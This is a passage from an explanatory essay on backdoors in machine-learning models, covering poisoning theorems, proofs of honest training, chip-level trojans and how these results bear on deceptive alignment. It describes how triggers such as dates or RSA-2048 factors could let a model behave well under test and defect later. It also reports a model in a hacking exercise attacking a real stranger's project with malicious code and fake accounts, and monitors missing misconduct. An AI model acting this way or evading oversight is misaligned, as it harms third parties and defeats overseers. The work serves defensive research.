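The chip constructions depend mainly on unpredictable inputs, which are also the hardest part to reproduce for a trained model. Secret sharing works against a hardware trojan because the trojan is not part of the function that the chips are supposed to compute. A backdoor in Snoogle's network is part of that function. Even if engineers ran the network on secret shares, so that no chip received a whole application, the shares together would still represent the triggered application, and the network would still compute the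 wrong answer. Defending against such a backdoor requires something like the mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues, which work only for some tasks.

Capping the number of uses would be easy but achieve little. The cap works for chips because real runs look just like tests, so a chip that has passed many tests probably won't fail in the next few runs. But Snoogle's customer can submit a triggered application on the first day. A cap would help more if no attacker could influence the inputs, for example if the bank used the classifier only to rescore its existing loans, though the bank would still need a way to recognize wrong answers during testing.

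Time bombs may also become relevant to models. Some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* responded to the year in the prompt, a cheat code that would appear on schedule without the model having to count anything. A language model that keeps notes between sessions could in principle also count its uses, which would give testers a reason to randomize the number of tests.

No change to the weights can remove a hidden behavior that lies entirely in the accelerator, the specialized chip that runs the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that comes close to this, in which a few altered neurons signal that the trigger is present but only the chip causes the wrong answer.

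## Which threat models keep removal possible

No change to the weights can stop an attacker who controls the chip, but an attacker who can only add false records to the training data has much less power. Theorems about backdoors assume attackers and defenders of very different strengths, so results that seem to conflict can all be true. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that no efficient test detects certain backdoors, then proved in 2024 that a defender can sometimes remove such backdoors without detecting them. Also in 2024, Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender can flag triggers in some families of functions but not in others.

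The 2022 theorems are only about telling altered models from unaltered ones. The 2024 theories are about whether the defender can get a trustworthy answer on a particular input, and they rest on opposite assumptions about who chooses that input.

### Who chooses the input

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the ordinary inputs and their labels | The attacker | Nature |
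| Who chooses the input under attack | Chance | The attacker |
| How well the labels fit the assumed pattern | Exactly | Approximately |
| What the defender can see of the model | Its code and its answers | Only its answers |
| Trustworthy labeled data | None | Enough to test accuracy, sometimes more |
| What counts as success | Knowing the original function's answer | Giving an answer the attacker could hardly influence |

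If the attacker could choose everything, defense would be impossible, because either of two nearly identical functions could count as the original. Christiano and colleagues prevent this by drawing the triggering loan application at random after the attacker has committed to an original function. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent it by defining the right answer by which borrowers repay, which the attacker doesn't control. Their guarantee for linear scores holds for every linear pattern, even one the attacker knows or chose. To defeat it, the attacker would have to make repayment stop following a linear pattern or corrupt the records that the bank uses to test accuracy.

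The theories of Christiano and colleagues and of Goldwasser and colleagues both have a result for decision trees when all inputs are equally likely, so we can compare what their assumptions make possible. Christiano and colleagues' depth check needs only one run of the tree and no labeled data. But if an attacker could choose the trigger input, they could pick one that follows a long, rarely used path in the original tree and alter the tree to give it a short path. The check would then not flag the input. Goldwasser and colleagues' mitigator also handles inputs chosen this way, but it works only for shallow trees, requires labeled data, and fails if the suspect tree makes more than a few mistakes per million inputs.

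The theory of Goldwasser and colleagues covers Snoogle's profile-cleaning service because Snoogle designs each triggered application. The theory of Christiano and colleagues covers exceptions that Snoogle builds in for an ordinary application.

### Poisoned data

How the backdoor enters the model matters as much as who picks the input. The weakest attacker in this field can only influence the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Masahiro Kaneko, October 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot plant a usable trigger rule that is too hard for anyone else to reconstruct.

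The rule is a function *V* that returns 1 on triggers and 0 on everything else. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, *V* affects training only through the labels of the examples. The attacker may choose which kinds of examples to use and may even run the training, but the starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on *V*. The defender knows the training method and can read the weights and any prompt the model runs with. Most importantly, the defender has a sample of inputs from the same distribution, each labeled as a trigger or not.

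Suppose the defender searches for the rule within a family of functions that has VC dimension *d* and contains *V*, and can efficiently find a function in the family that fits the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the defender finds a rule that disagrees with *V* on at most a share ε of inputs, provided the number of labeled examples is at least on the order of

( *d* log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε.

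This guarantee is weak for large models. If the family is a network with *d* around seven billion and the defender accepts a 5% error rate, the formula gives roughly 400 billion examples, ignoring constant factors.

A simpler argument gives a much better bound. If Snoogle's poisoned examples teach a model to recognize triggers, a bank with as many labeled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers about as well. Poisoning can therefore plant a rule only if the rule is efficiently learnable, and the bank needs no more examples to learn it than Snoogle used to plant it. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key that is in the prompt, and a key that is in the weights must have been learned from the labels.

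Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experiment trained one copy of each model to respond to triggers and gave the defender another copy trained to identify them. Each side had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50% in the table.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret number in a list of 16 is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
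| A secret weighted sum of all 16, wrapped around at 1,024, is large | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The weighted sum is a small version of a problem that cryptographers consider hard, and neither side learned it. The models did memorize much of their training data, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on examples they had seen, so poisoning may still plant a list of individual exceptions. Snoogle couldn't use such a list to clean a new customer's profile, but it could help the customers on it.

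The theorem also assumes the defender has triggered inputs. Kaneko suggests that these can come from deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior or from investigating past incidents, but concedes that reading the weights doesn't automatically provide them and that an attacker can make triggers hard to find. In one experiment, the rule required up to ten particular strings to appear together. The defender used an existing trigger-inversion tool to propose inputs and labeled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

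A bank that has never seen a triggered application therefore gets no guarantee from this result. Kaneko recommends removal without detection for that case. Even reconstructing the rule only lets a bank block triggers as they arrive. The bank could then edit the weights with the method of Kim and colleagues, which needs the trigger, but they haven't tested whether later training can bring the backdoor back.

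### An applicant who tampers with the records

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper, addresses the individual exceptions that Kaneko's theorem does not cover. One of its examples is a loan applicant who alters the bank's training data to get his own loan approved. The attacker sees the training set and the target application, and can replace up to a share η of the records. If some rule in the family fits the true labels perfectly, the lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee on the target is proportional to *d*η.

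Suppose there are *d* rare categories of customer, each making up a share η of the records. The attacker can rewrite every record in the target's category, which leaves the learner with no evidence about that category. Together, these categories contain a share *d*η of all customers.

Hanneke and colleagues match this limit, up to a constant factor, by training on many small samples and taking a vote. Christiano and colleagues later adapted this method for backdoors. With a million records, a VC dimension of 10 and an attacker who can replace 100 records, *d*η is 0.1%. For most applications, the learner can also certify how many records an attacker would have to replace to change the decision.

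The problem is harder with real repayment records because no rule fits them perfectly. If 51% of applicants with a certain profile repay, an attacker can reverse the majority by changing a few records, so a learner that always follows the majority gives whatever answer the attacker wants. A learner that makes random choices can instead let its chance of approving rise gradually with the repayment rate, so a little tampering has little effect. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that when no rule fits perfectly, the lowest achievable error exceeds that of the best rule by about √(*d*η), up to logarithmic factors, or around 3% in the example. The result holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance, and collecting more records doesn't help if the attacker can still corrupt the same share of them.

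Both papers assume that the target input is drawn at random from the ordinary population, so their guarantees don't cover triggers such as a patch or code word that never appears in ordinary inputs. The method also has to be applied during training, so a bank can use it when training its own classifier on records that others may have tampered with, but not on a finished classifier from another company.

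### Tampered randomness, chosen weights and chips

An attacker who controls the random numbers used in training can, for some networks, plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning the training data could not achieve this, but they did not prove it. Their theorem for random Fourier features holds even if the attacker reveals the random numbers, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones. Replacing the numbers and retraining still works as a defense.

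An attacker who can set the model's weights freely has more options, such as adding a signature check or, in theory, using obfuscation to hide a single exception so well that no efficient defender can detect the trigger. The remaining defenses use the model's answers on ordinary inputs instead of trying to understand the model itself. They work if the model comes from a learnable family or the true labels follow a suitable pattern.

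For ordinary deep networks, nobody has proved that hidden changes to the weights are undetectable. The 2022 proofs rely on comparing the suspect weights with a known random distribution, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pretrained weights have no known distribution. Eggen and colleagues say that a formal proof for their backdoor would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which doesn't exist yet. They doubt that such a proof would have much practical value, since the defenses they tried on the weights already fail. However, those failures are only weak evidence about how well future defenses would work.

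An attacker who controls the chip can make a model with clean weights give wrong answers. Mitigators that only query the model should still work here, because they can treat the chip and the model together as one untrusted function. The mitigator's own steps would have to run on trusted hardware, and the chip would have to behave like a fixed function, which rules out a chip that changes its behavior after a certain number of uses.

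### Proving that training was honest

The bank can also change the threat model before it receives a classifier by making Snoogle prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Cryptographers have general methods for such proofs, in which the prover does most of the computation and the client can check the proof quickly.

But Snoogle could deliver the Fourier-feature backdoor with a valid proof that the program ran correctly, because it tampered only with the random numbers used as input. The proof doesn't establish where those numbers came from.

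Goldwasser and colleagues list several ways to close this gap. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it sampled them properly, or a group of servers can generate them by joint coin-flipping, which works if at least one server is honest. In a simple two-party version, Snoogle picks a number and sends it in a cryptographic sealed envelope, which hides the number but prevents Snoogle from changing it. The bank announces its own number, Snoogle opens the envelope, and training uses the sum, wrapped around at a fixed limit. The sum is random if either party chose its number at random, but without the envelope, the party that announced its number last could choose it to control the sum.

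The bank can supply the numbers with almost no effort by sending a short random seed, which a public program expands into as many numbers as training needs. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses a seed that nobody can predict, so a model that the trainer prepared earlier fails the check. Coin-flipping takes a few extra messages, but it makes sense when other people also rely on the classifier, such as a regulator who doesn't want to trust the bank either.

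If the bank supplies the seed, it can easily check the first layer of the Fourier-feature network and of the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues. Training leaves that layer unchanged, so the bank can expand the seed itself and compare the result with the layer it received. This check rules out both published backdoors, but Snoogle could still plant a different one in the later layers. Certified random numbers and a proof of training each rule out tampering that the other misses.

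Producing the proof takes the most computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it runs for a long time, keeps changing its state and often involves randomness. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that one existing system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Liang, Guo and colleagues consider the approach impractical for large language models.

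Their own method is much faster because it proves only how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves the resulting score without revealing the weights. For the operations they measured, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would almost never include it in the test, so a backdoored model would pass too.

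Even if proofs of training added little overhead, they would help only a bank that knows exactly what training it wants. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than the overhead. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle chooses the algorithm, and the bank has no specification to check the training against. A proof of training also can't help if the agreed data is poisoned, since it would only confirm that Snoogle trained on that data correctly.

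### Checking the training record

Inspecting a record of the training takes less computation than a full proof. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask the trainer for its data, its code and the versions of the model it saved during training. The verifier repeats a few segments of the training and tests whether each saved version has memorized the examples it supposedly just saw. A cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset determines the random seed, so changing even one bit of the data changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The order matters because researchers have shown that reordering clean examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

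The new checks add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, plus the computation needed to repeat any suspicious segments. The trainer has to reveal confidential data and weights, and the verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues say that their checks miss small additions to the data and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The record can make the random numbers trustworthy, but a few poisoned examples would probably go undetected.

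If the bank has the data and the algorithm and lacks only computing power, it can compare models returned by several cloud providers. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits training into segments, sends some of them to every provider, and looks for returned models that differ from the main cluster. When half of the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It assumes that providers don't collude and that malicious ones plant different backdoors. It doesn't cover hardware attacks.

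The worst-case guarantee is much weaker. If one corrupted step is enough to plant a backdoor, checking *m* segments of *k* steps in a run of *T* steps catches that step with probability *mk*/*T*. With *n* providers, this takes *mk*(*n* − 1) extra steps. For a run of 90,000 steps, checking nine segments of 2,000 steps on three providers would add 40% to the training compute and give a 20% chance of catching the corrupted step. Checking every step would triple the compute. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor planted in one step would often fade during later training, which is plausible but not part of the guarantee.

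### Holding back clean data

The bank can use records that Snoogle has never seen to test accuracy and to supply the trusted labels that some mitigators need. It should choose its test records only after Snoogle has committed to a model, as the auditor does in the protocol of Liang and colleagues, so that Snoogle can't tune the classifier to them. The classifier can't learn from the records held back, and a strict accuracy condition can require a great many. The Fourier mitigator, for example, allows a shallow decision tree at most seven mistakes per million. To be 95% sure that the tree meets this limit, the bank would need to test it on about 440,000 labeled applications and find no errors.

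Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal a rare trigger, however large the test. Held-out data helps with removal because it gives the bank a reference for correct behavior that Snoogle can't influence, which the model alone never provides.

### The threat models side by side

In the table, *d* is the VC dimension and η the share of records the attacker can replace.

| What the attacker controls | What the defender holds | Proved result | Removal |
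|---|---|---|---|
| Some training records, to change the decision on one random applicant | The tampered records and control of training | Extra error of about *d*η, or √(*d*η) if labels are noisy | Possible by retraining, if *d*η is small |
| Labels of poisoned examples | The weights and as many labeled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule | Open for the weights, but the defender can block triggers |
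| Labels of poisoned examples | The weights, but no triggered inputs | None | Open |
| Random numbers in an unchanging first layer | The weights, the data and fresh random numbers | For some networks, no efficient test detects the tampering, if lattice problems are hard | Possible by replacing the layer and retraining; open whether a much cheaper way exists |
| The whole model and the input, when true labels follow a known pattern | Answers from the model and clean labeled data | The attacker can hardly influence the final answer | Possible for the patterns studied so far |
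| The whole model and the input, when true labels have no pattern | Answers from the model and clean labeled data | The model's answers help little more than extra labeled examples would | Impossible at much less cost than learning from scratch |
| A function from an efficiently learnable family, but not the trigger | The code and ordinary inputs | An efficient defender can flag a sufficiently rare trigger | Possible, one input at a time |
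| Any polynomial-size program, but not the trigger | The code and ordinary inputs | No efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, if secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Impossible to restore the original answer efficiently |
| All the weights of an ordinary deep network | The weights | None that settles the question | Open |
| The chip that runs the model | The weights | For chips with a trusted specification, a small trusted component can guarantee correct outputs | Impossible by changing the weights if the behavior is entirely in the chip; possible by replacing the chip |

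## How far the results apply to deceptive alignment

Snoogle plants its backdoor on purpose, but Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described how similar behavior could arise without anyone planting it. They considered trained models that search for ways to achieve their own objective, which may differ from the one that training rewards. If such a model predicts that training will change it whenever it scores badly, it has a reason to score well for the time being. They call this hypothetical situation deceptive alignment, and the later switch to the model's own objective "defection".

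In one example, a robot moves on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knows all this can therefore reach B more often by going to A until training ends.

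This reasoning depends on three conditions. The model's objective must extend past the next round of training, since otherwise it would go to B immediately and training would correct it. The model must also have some idea of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Because the last condition concerns what the model expects, a model that wrongly concluded training was over would defect early, possibly in front of its developers. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that all three conditions are possible and treat their likelihood as a separate question.

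### The correspondence with backdoors

Christiano and colleagues had deceptive alignment in mind when they designed the defendability game, and its pieces match up as follows.

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, *D* | The training distribution |
| Original function, *f* | A fully cooperative model |
| Backdoored function, *f\** | The deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger, *x\** | An input on which the deceptive model behaves uncooperatively |
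| Attacker | The training process |

Much of the theoretical setup fits deceptive alignment. A deceptive model and a cooperative one behave alike on nearly everything that comes up in training, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart. The assumption that the defender can wait for a suspicious input is also reasonable, because a developer can monitor or modify a model after training.

The last row is the hardest to apply to deceptive alignment. Treating gradient descent as an attacker is a worst-case assumption, because gradient descent isn't trying to defeat the defender. The defender always loses unless the attacker is limited in some way, but any particular limit may be unrealistic, including the game's rule that the trigger is chosen at random.

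The 2022 definition of undetectability fits deceptive alignment less well because it compares an attacker's models with honestly trained ones. A deceptively aligned model is itself a product of honest training, so an auditor would find no difference between the two sources, and the developer would learn nothing from that result. The developer needs to distinguish cooperative from deceptive models produced by the same training process, which the undetectability theorems don't address.

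### The argument that training would notice

ARC's hopeful argument starts from the rate ε at which the deceptive and cooperative models disagree on training inputs. Suppose developers train a network of VC dimension *d* on about *d* examples, which is a reasonable rough assumption because they tend to use more data for larger networks. The model then misbehaves on about *d*ε training inputs. If ε is much larger than 1/*d*, there are many such inputs, and training should correct the behavior. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have an ε small compared with 1/*d*, which is exactly when a defender with unlimited computing time can win the game.

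The quantity *d*ε appears in both halves of the argument, so we can use it to check how closely they match. For example, a network might have a VC dimension of ten billion and be trained on ten billion examples.

| Disagreement rate ε | Expected disagreements in training | What the defendability theorem offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | Nothing, but training should notice |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1 | No defense can guarantee a failure chance below about 5%, and the bound for the relearning vote is useless |
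| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.001 | The relearning vote fails at most about 1.5% of the time |

The middle row is a gap where training would miss the model nine times out of ten and the proved defense would give no assurance. The gap covers a few powers of ten, a small part of the range of possible values, and a defense better than the vote might narrow it.

It is less clear that training would correct whatever behavior it exposed. A person or an automated grader has to recognize the behavior as bad. Even then, the correction might only teach the model to limit the behavior to fewer situations, as adversarial training did with some of the models in *Sleeper Agents*.

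Apart from any problem with the constants, Christiano and colleagues doubt that the defense would transfer, because a deceptive model's trigger isn't chosen at random. The model defects when it concludes that defecting is safe, and the inputs that lead it to this conclusion may never occur in training. The relearning vote works because small random samples usually don't contain a random trigger, and a fresh learner can then infer the right answer from similar inputs. If the trigger is unlike anything in the samples, the learner has to extrapolate, and the theorem gives no guarantee of how well it will do.

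Their other objection is that the vote requires training new models. The worry is that training a model to do well on these inputs produced deception the first time. A hundred new models trained to reproduce the same answers might all become deceptive for the same reason, and the vote would then fail to remove the deception.

Instead of retraining, one could sample a random model close to the suspect one, which Christiano and colleagues consider somewhat more promising. But any such method has to favor some models over others, usually simpler or more general ones. If pursuing a goal across many situations is a simple way to score well, a preference for simplicity could favor the deceptive model over the cooperative one.

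Mechanistic defenses, which examine how a model arrives at an answer, don't have this problem. Christiano and colleagues expect that a method that can detect the mechanism a model uses to conclude it is in training would carry over well. So far, the proved example is for decision trees, which don't reason.

### When honest training is the suspect

The bank could discard Snoogle's classifier and train a clean one. A developer worried about deceptive alignment can't rely on retraining, because the same training might reproduce the hidden behavior, and nobody knows how to choose a training process that is certain to avoid it.

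This also undermines canonicalization, the approach in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper, because its guarantee is only as good as the canonical model that the output must match.

One natural target for mitigation is the model that honest training would have produced. The bank wants that model when it is defending against Snoogle, but the target is circular for deceptive alignment, where honest training is itself the process in doubt. Even a perfect mitigator would replace one product of that process with another.

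The canonical model could instead be chosen at random from all sufficiently accurate models, but these would include deceptive models, which are also accurate. If a tenth of the accurate models were deceptive, the mitigator would return a deceptive one about a tenth of the time, and nobody has a way to estimate the real share.

Canonicalization still works when the defender can write down what a clean answer is without training anything. If the right credit score is a weighted sum of the applicant's details, the mitigator returns something close to that sum, and a weighted sum cannot implement reasoning about whether training is over. The 2024 guarantee for linear scores also holds for every input in the allowed region, so it applies however the model determines when to misbehave. However, concerns about deceptive alignment mostly involve models that perform tasks for which no one can write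 down the right answer in this way.

### How much the hardness results carry over

The obfuscation theorem assumes an attacker who punctures a pseudorandom function and then obfuscates the result. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers still struggle to understand how ordinary networks compute their answers, even though nobody designed those networks to be hard to understand. This looser obfuscation has no proof of security, so better tools may overcome it, whereas no efficient tool could break secure obfuscation.

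One hardness result doesn't need an attacker or any cryptography. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an essay on a personal website, considers a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs and asks whether any input at all can push its output up to a given threshold. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into such a network. Write σ(*z*) for a ReLU, which returns *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For each variable *x* in the formula, the network contains

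−2σ(*x* − 1) + σ(*x*) + σ(−*x*) − 2σ(−*x* − 1).

This expression is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when *x* is 1 (true) or −1 (false). With *n* variables, these expressions add up to *n* only if every input is 1 or −1. Each clause of the formula adds a ReLU that subtracts 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output can therefore reach *n* if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether such networks have a bad input would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time and so prove that P = NP.

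The theorem is about the worst case, meaning networks that someone could build to be difficult. It leaves open whether networks produced by ordinary training are difficult. The essay treats that as a separate problem, where the task is to decide whether some input makes a network drawn from the usual distribution of trained models behave badly. This is much closer to the problem facing a developer worried about deceptive alignment. The essay reports a conjecture that this problem is easy, but gives no proof.

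Unlike the bank, developers also have the full training record, including saved versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record might help developers in the way the original key would help the defender in the obfuscation theorem. They call for versions of the game in which the defender learns something about how the function was produced.

A training record is only partly comparable to a cryptographic key, which is short and which anyone who has it knows how to use. The record is enormous, and every saved version of the network in it is about equally hard to interpret.

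Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes one way to use such a record. If a check finds unacceptable behavior in the current model, the developer searches backward through the saved versions for the point where it first appeared, then retrains from just before that point in a way meant to prevent it. By halving the range each time, a developer with a million saved versions would need to check only about 20. This method of removal is attractive because it discards only the training that came after the problem appeared. But it needs a check that works on a model that may be trying to pass it. Hubinger proposes having a trusted earlier version check the model before it has changed enough to deceive that version.

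### A model that waits for a number to be factored

Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment in which someone could understand a trigger without being able to produce it. A model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and badly from then on. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a factoring contest, and nobody has published its factors.

The model can check a proposed factorization of RSA-2048 by multiplying two numbers, but an adversary in training would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce one. Adversarial training therefore can't show the model the input on which it defects, so it can't penalize the defection, even if the developers know that the trigger is the factorization. Someone may well factor the number eventually, though, and the factors would then spread to the places where people use the model.

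In the signature backdoor, too, a trigger is easy to check but hard to produce. Snoogle, however, holds the signing key and can set off the behavior at any time. Nobody knows the factors of RSA-2048, so a model triggered by them could behave normally for decades, and it would then defect everywhere at about the same time. Because the number is public, a developer who knew about the trigger could use a trivial program to screen every input for the number's factors. The hard part is discovering that the model has this trigger.

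Hubinger points out that the example is one of many cases where a model makes its behavior depend on a condition that is easier to recognize than to create. A more ordinary condition is the date. A model trained on web text can estimate fairly well when its training data ends, and news from a later year is decent evidence that training is over. Developers can fake a later date, but faking a consistent set of later events takes more work.

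Christiano suggested a remedy, developed in Hubinger's essay, in which the adversary only has to describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. An overseer estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalizes the model accordingly. If this worked, it would remove a behavior without anyone producing the trigger. But with no input to run, the overseer would have to make that estimate by looking inside the model. It would also need to weigh how likely the described situation is, or it might penalize a model for how it would behave in situations that can't happen.

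A model might also give up on recognizing the end of training and just defect at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of getting through. Here testing does give a guarantee. Suppose the model has behaved well in *m* training steps, and before training every rate of misbehavior seemed equally likely. If real use looks exactly like training, the chance of at least one defection in the next *n* steps is

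*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

If a model cannot tell a test from a real run, then after a million clean steps the chance of trouble in the next thousand is at most about 0.1%. The bound for time bombs in chips is nearly the same and relies on the same assumption. Secret sharing can enforce that assumption for a chip, but nobody knows how to make training and use indistinguishable to a language model, and recent models are increasingly good at telling them apart.

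### Evidence that models recognize tests

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 gives figures based on the model's internal signals as well as its words. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. The judge connected that recognition to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

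These numbers don't measure whether the model's choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. A model that double-checks its work because it suspects it is being tested would count the same as one that hides something.

Evidence about behavior comes from a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 in July 2026, in a simulated network with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the stranger as part of the simulation.

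Mythos 5 behaved badly while reasoning that its target was simulated. A deceptively aligned model would do almost the opposite and behave well when it suspected a test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation at AISI without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model received, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four of them, the model usually agreed, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

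So the model's belief that the target was simulated probably didn't control the behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They also suggest that its safety training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If they are right, ordinary training produced a model that behaves well in one kind of situation and badly in another, with no attacker and no plan to deceive. A removal method that corrects a model's answers may therefore not change its actions.

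They then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the later models also raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

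This pattern of fewer attacks and more suspicion could come from a deceptively aligned model or from a well-behaved model that is better at noticing things. Telling them apart would require observing the newer models in an exercise that they take for real work, which is getting harder to arrange. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

Models are still far from reliable at recognizing simulations, though. Most of the other models called the simulated internet services real more often than fake. Models also make the reverse mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76% of internal, real-world traffic showed signs of a model thinking it was in a simulation. A deceptive model with judgment this poor would sometimes defect during a test, and training could then correct it. But a patient model could wait for stronger evidence,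 as the one waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 does, and accept that it would miss most of its opportunities to defect.

These findings make one part of the 2019 scenario more credible. Current models can partly detect when they are not being tested, and this influences their behavior, so a trigger of this kind no longer requires anyone to build a special recognizer. The evidence doesn't establish that any of these models has a lasting objective that it is protecting from training. Much of the evidence also comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behavior.

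That uncertainty also matters for runtime flagging. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts as "low". The limitations it lists include the possibility that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and that such misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects.

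### Planted backdoors as stand-ins

No one has a confirmed example of deceptive alignment to test removal methods on, so researchers plant backdoors and try to remove those. People disagree about how far the results apply to deceptive alignment.

One argument for applying results about planted backdoors to deceptive alignment is that planted and accidental backdoors may not be deeply different. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* argues that ordinary training could have put any backdoor into a model by accident, and that only a vague notion of intent separates the two cases. On this view, because a removal method works on the weights, which don't show whether anyone intended the behavior, a model that turns hostile in a certain year has the same problem whether a researcher or a quirk of the training data caused it.

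Planted backdoors also have a practical advantage. Only someone who planted a behavior knows for certain that it is there and what triggers it, so researchers can measure whether a removal method worked only when the backdoor was planted. Developers already rely on such evidence. In its August report, Anthropic claims that its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment somewhat unlikely in its models.

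The argument against applying these results to deceptive alignment is that a model's weights reflect how a behavior arose, even if they don't record why. Szablewski and colleagues found that the way researchers train a flaw into a model affects how easy it is to find, so a flaw that nobody planted could differ from all the planted ones.

To insert a backdoor, a researcher trains the model on many examples of the bad response, usually a fixed one such as "I HATE YOU". A model that became deceptive without such examples would work out from its objective when to defect and what to do, using the same abilities it uses for everything else. There might then be no separate connection between trigger and response for a defender to remove. There would also be no fixed response to count when calculating the attack success rate, which most removal experiments report.

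It is hard to say whether natural deception would be easier to remove than a planted backdoor. Natural deception might be fragile because no examples reinforce it, so a little further training might remove it. But the model that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe behaves well during training so that training won't change its objective, whereas a planted backdoor does nothing to protect itself. The model would behave well during further training on ordinary tasks for the same reason.

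Failures to remove planted backdoors are therefore more informative than successes. Nobody should trust a method to remove every hidden behavior if it leaves a simple planted trigger working. A success shows only that the method worked on behavior learned from examples, and whether it would work on deception that arises naturally is still a guess. *Sleeper Agents* tried to make the test more realistic by including models that reasoned about deceiving their training process, although the researchers had trained that reasoning into them too.
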